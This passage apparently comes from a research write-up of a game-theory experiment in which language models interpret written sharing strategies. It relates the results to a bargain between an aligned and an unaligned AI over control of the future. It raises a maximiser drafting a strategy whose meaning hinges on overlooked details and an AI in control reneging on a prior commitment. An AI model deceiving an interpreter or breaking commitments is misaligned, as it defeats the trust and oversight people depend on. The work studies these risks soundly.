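Mirror is FairBot written in English, and its success supports the theory. It never shared with a player that would have given it nothing. Universalizability instead decides based on how a player treats its own copies, so it shared with Cooperation coalition and got nothing back. JustBot has the same weakness, because it also decides based on how its opponent treats another player.

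Two Mirrors shared with each other, as two FairBots do, but for a different reason. The rule "share if the other would share with me" is consistent with both sharing and with both keeping everything. FairBots reach cooperation through Löb's theorem, whereas the Mirrors shared because the language model interpreting the documents in Glass's game picked the cooperative answer. Glass therefore describes this as a feature of the arena rather than the strategy. Two AIs bargaining over the future would have no neutral reader to make that choice or to carry out both documents faithfully.

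Different models interpreted the documents fairly consistently. Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judge the same rounds, and they agreed with Opus on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. The disagreements all concerned borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as too generous. But these documents were short and written to be understood. A maximiser could write one whose meaning depends on a detail that most readers overlook.

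### Cooperators that punish each other

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry are both meant to reward cooperators and punish defectors, but each kept everything when it met the other. They lost the benefit of sharing because they treat a third player, Generous, differently. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because unconditional generosity also helps defectors, while Chivalry punishes any player that takes from Generous.

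The same could happen in the bargain. An aligned AI that uses PrudentBot refuses to cooperate with unconditional cooperators, so an unaligned AI with a rule like Chivalry's would refuse to deal with it, even though both might be willing to share on nearly any other terms.

Glass also modelled how the mix of strategies would change as authors switched to the ones that earned more. With strong selection, 79.6% of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with equal numbers of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and Generous almost disappeared. The rest ended with a mixture in which Chivalry protected Generous and Cooperation coalition almost disappeared. Players in both mixtures almost always shared with each other, so most of what Generous and Cooperation coalition lost by fighting was wasted.

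Even an author who cares only about everyone's total payoff shouldn't choose Generous. When Glass assigned a single strategy to all such authors and let the others adapt, Generous ranked eighth of nine for total welfare, ahead of only Selfish. Conditional strategies did better because they gave the selfish authors a reason to cooperate. An aligned AI that cares somewhat about the maximiser's values would also do better to make its generosity conditional.

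These conclusions depend on the payoffs. If each side values an equal share at less than half of what the dictator gains by keeping everything, the population becomes mostly Selfish. A paperclip maximiser with linear value is exactly at this threshold. It would need more than half, as in the 60/40 deal, but Glass's dictators can't offer unequal shares.

The documents also bind their authors before anyone becomes dictator, so even a causal reasoner has a reason to submit one that commits it to sharing. Alice's aligned AI, however, can reconsider after the coin lands, so Glass's results support agreeing to a bargain in advance but don't show that an AI in control would honour it.

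### Other ways to support cooperation

*CoopEval* (2026) tests language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games where self-interest works against cooperation. According to Glass's summary, it compares repeated play, reputation, mediators and binding contracts, and finds that models that reason better defect more readily in one-shot games. None of the four methods lets the models read each other's strategies. Contracts come closest, but they need an outside enforcer, which a bargain between the aligned and unaligned AI lacks.

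Glass suggests that the models might defect because they can't see what the other player will do, and that the same reasoning would lead them to cooperate conditionally if they could see it. This is plausible, but the dictator game doesn't test it, because its models only interpret strategies and never choose one. A direct test would have the same models write strategies for a one-shot game and let the opponent read them in only half the matches.
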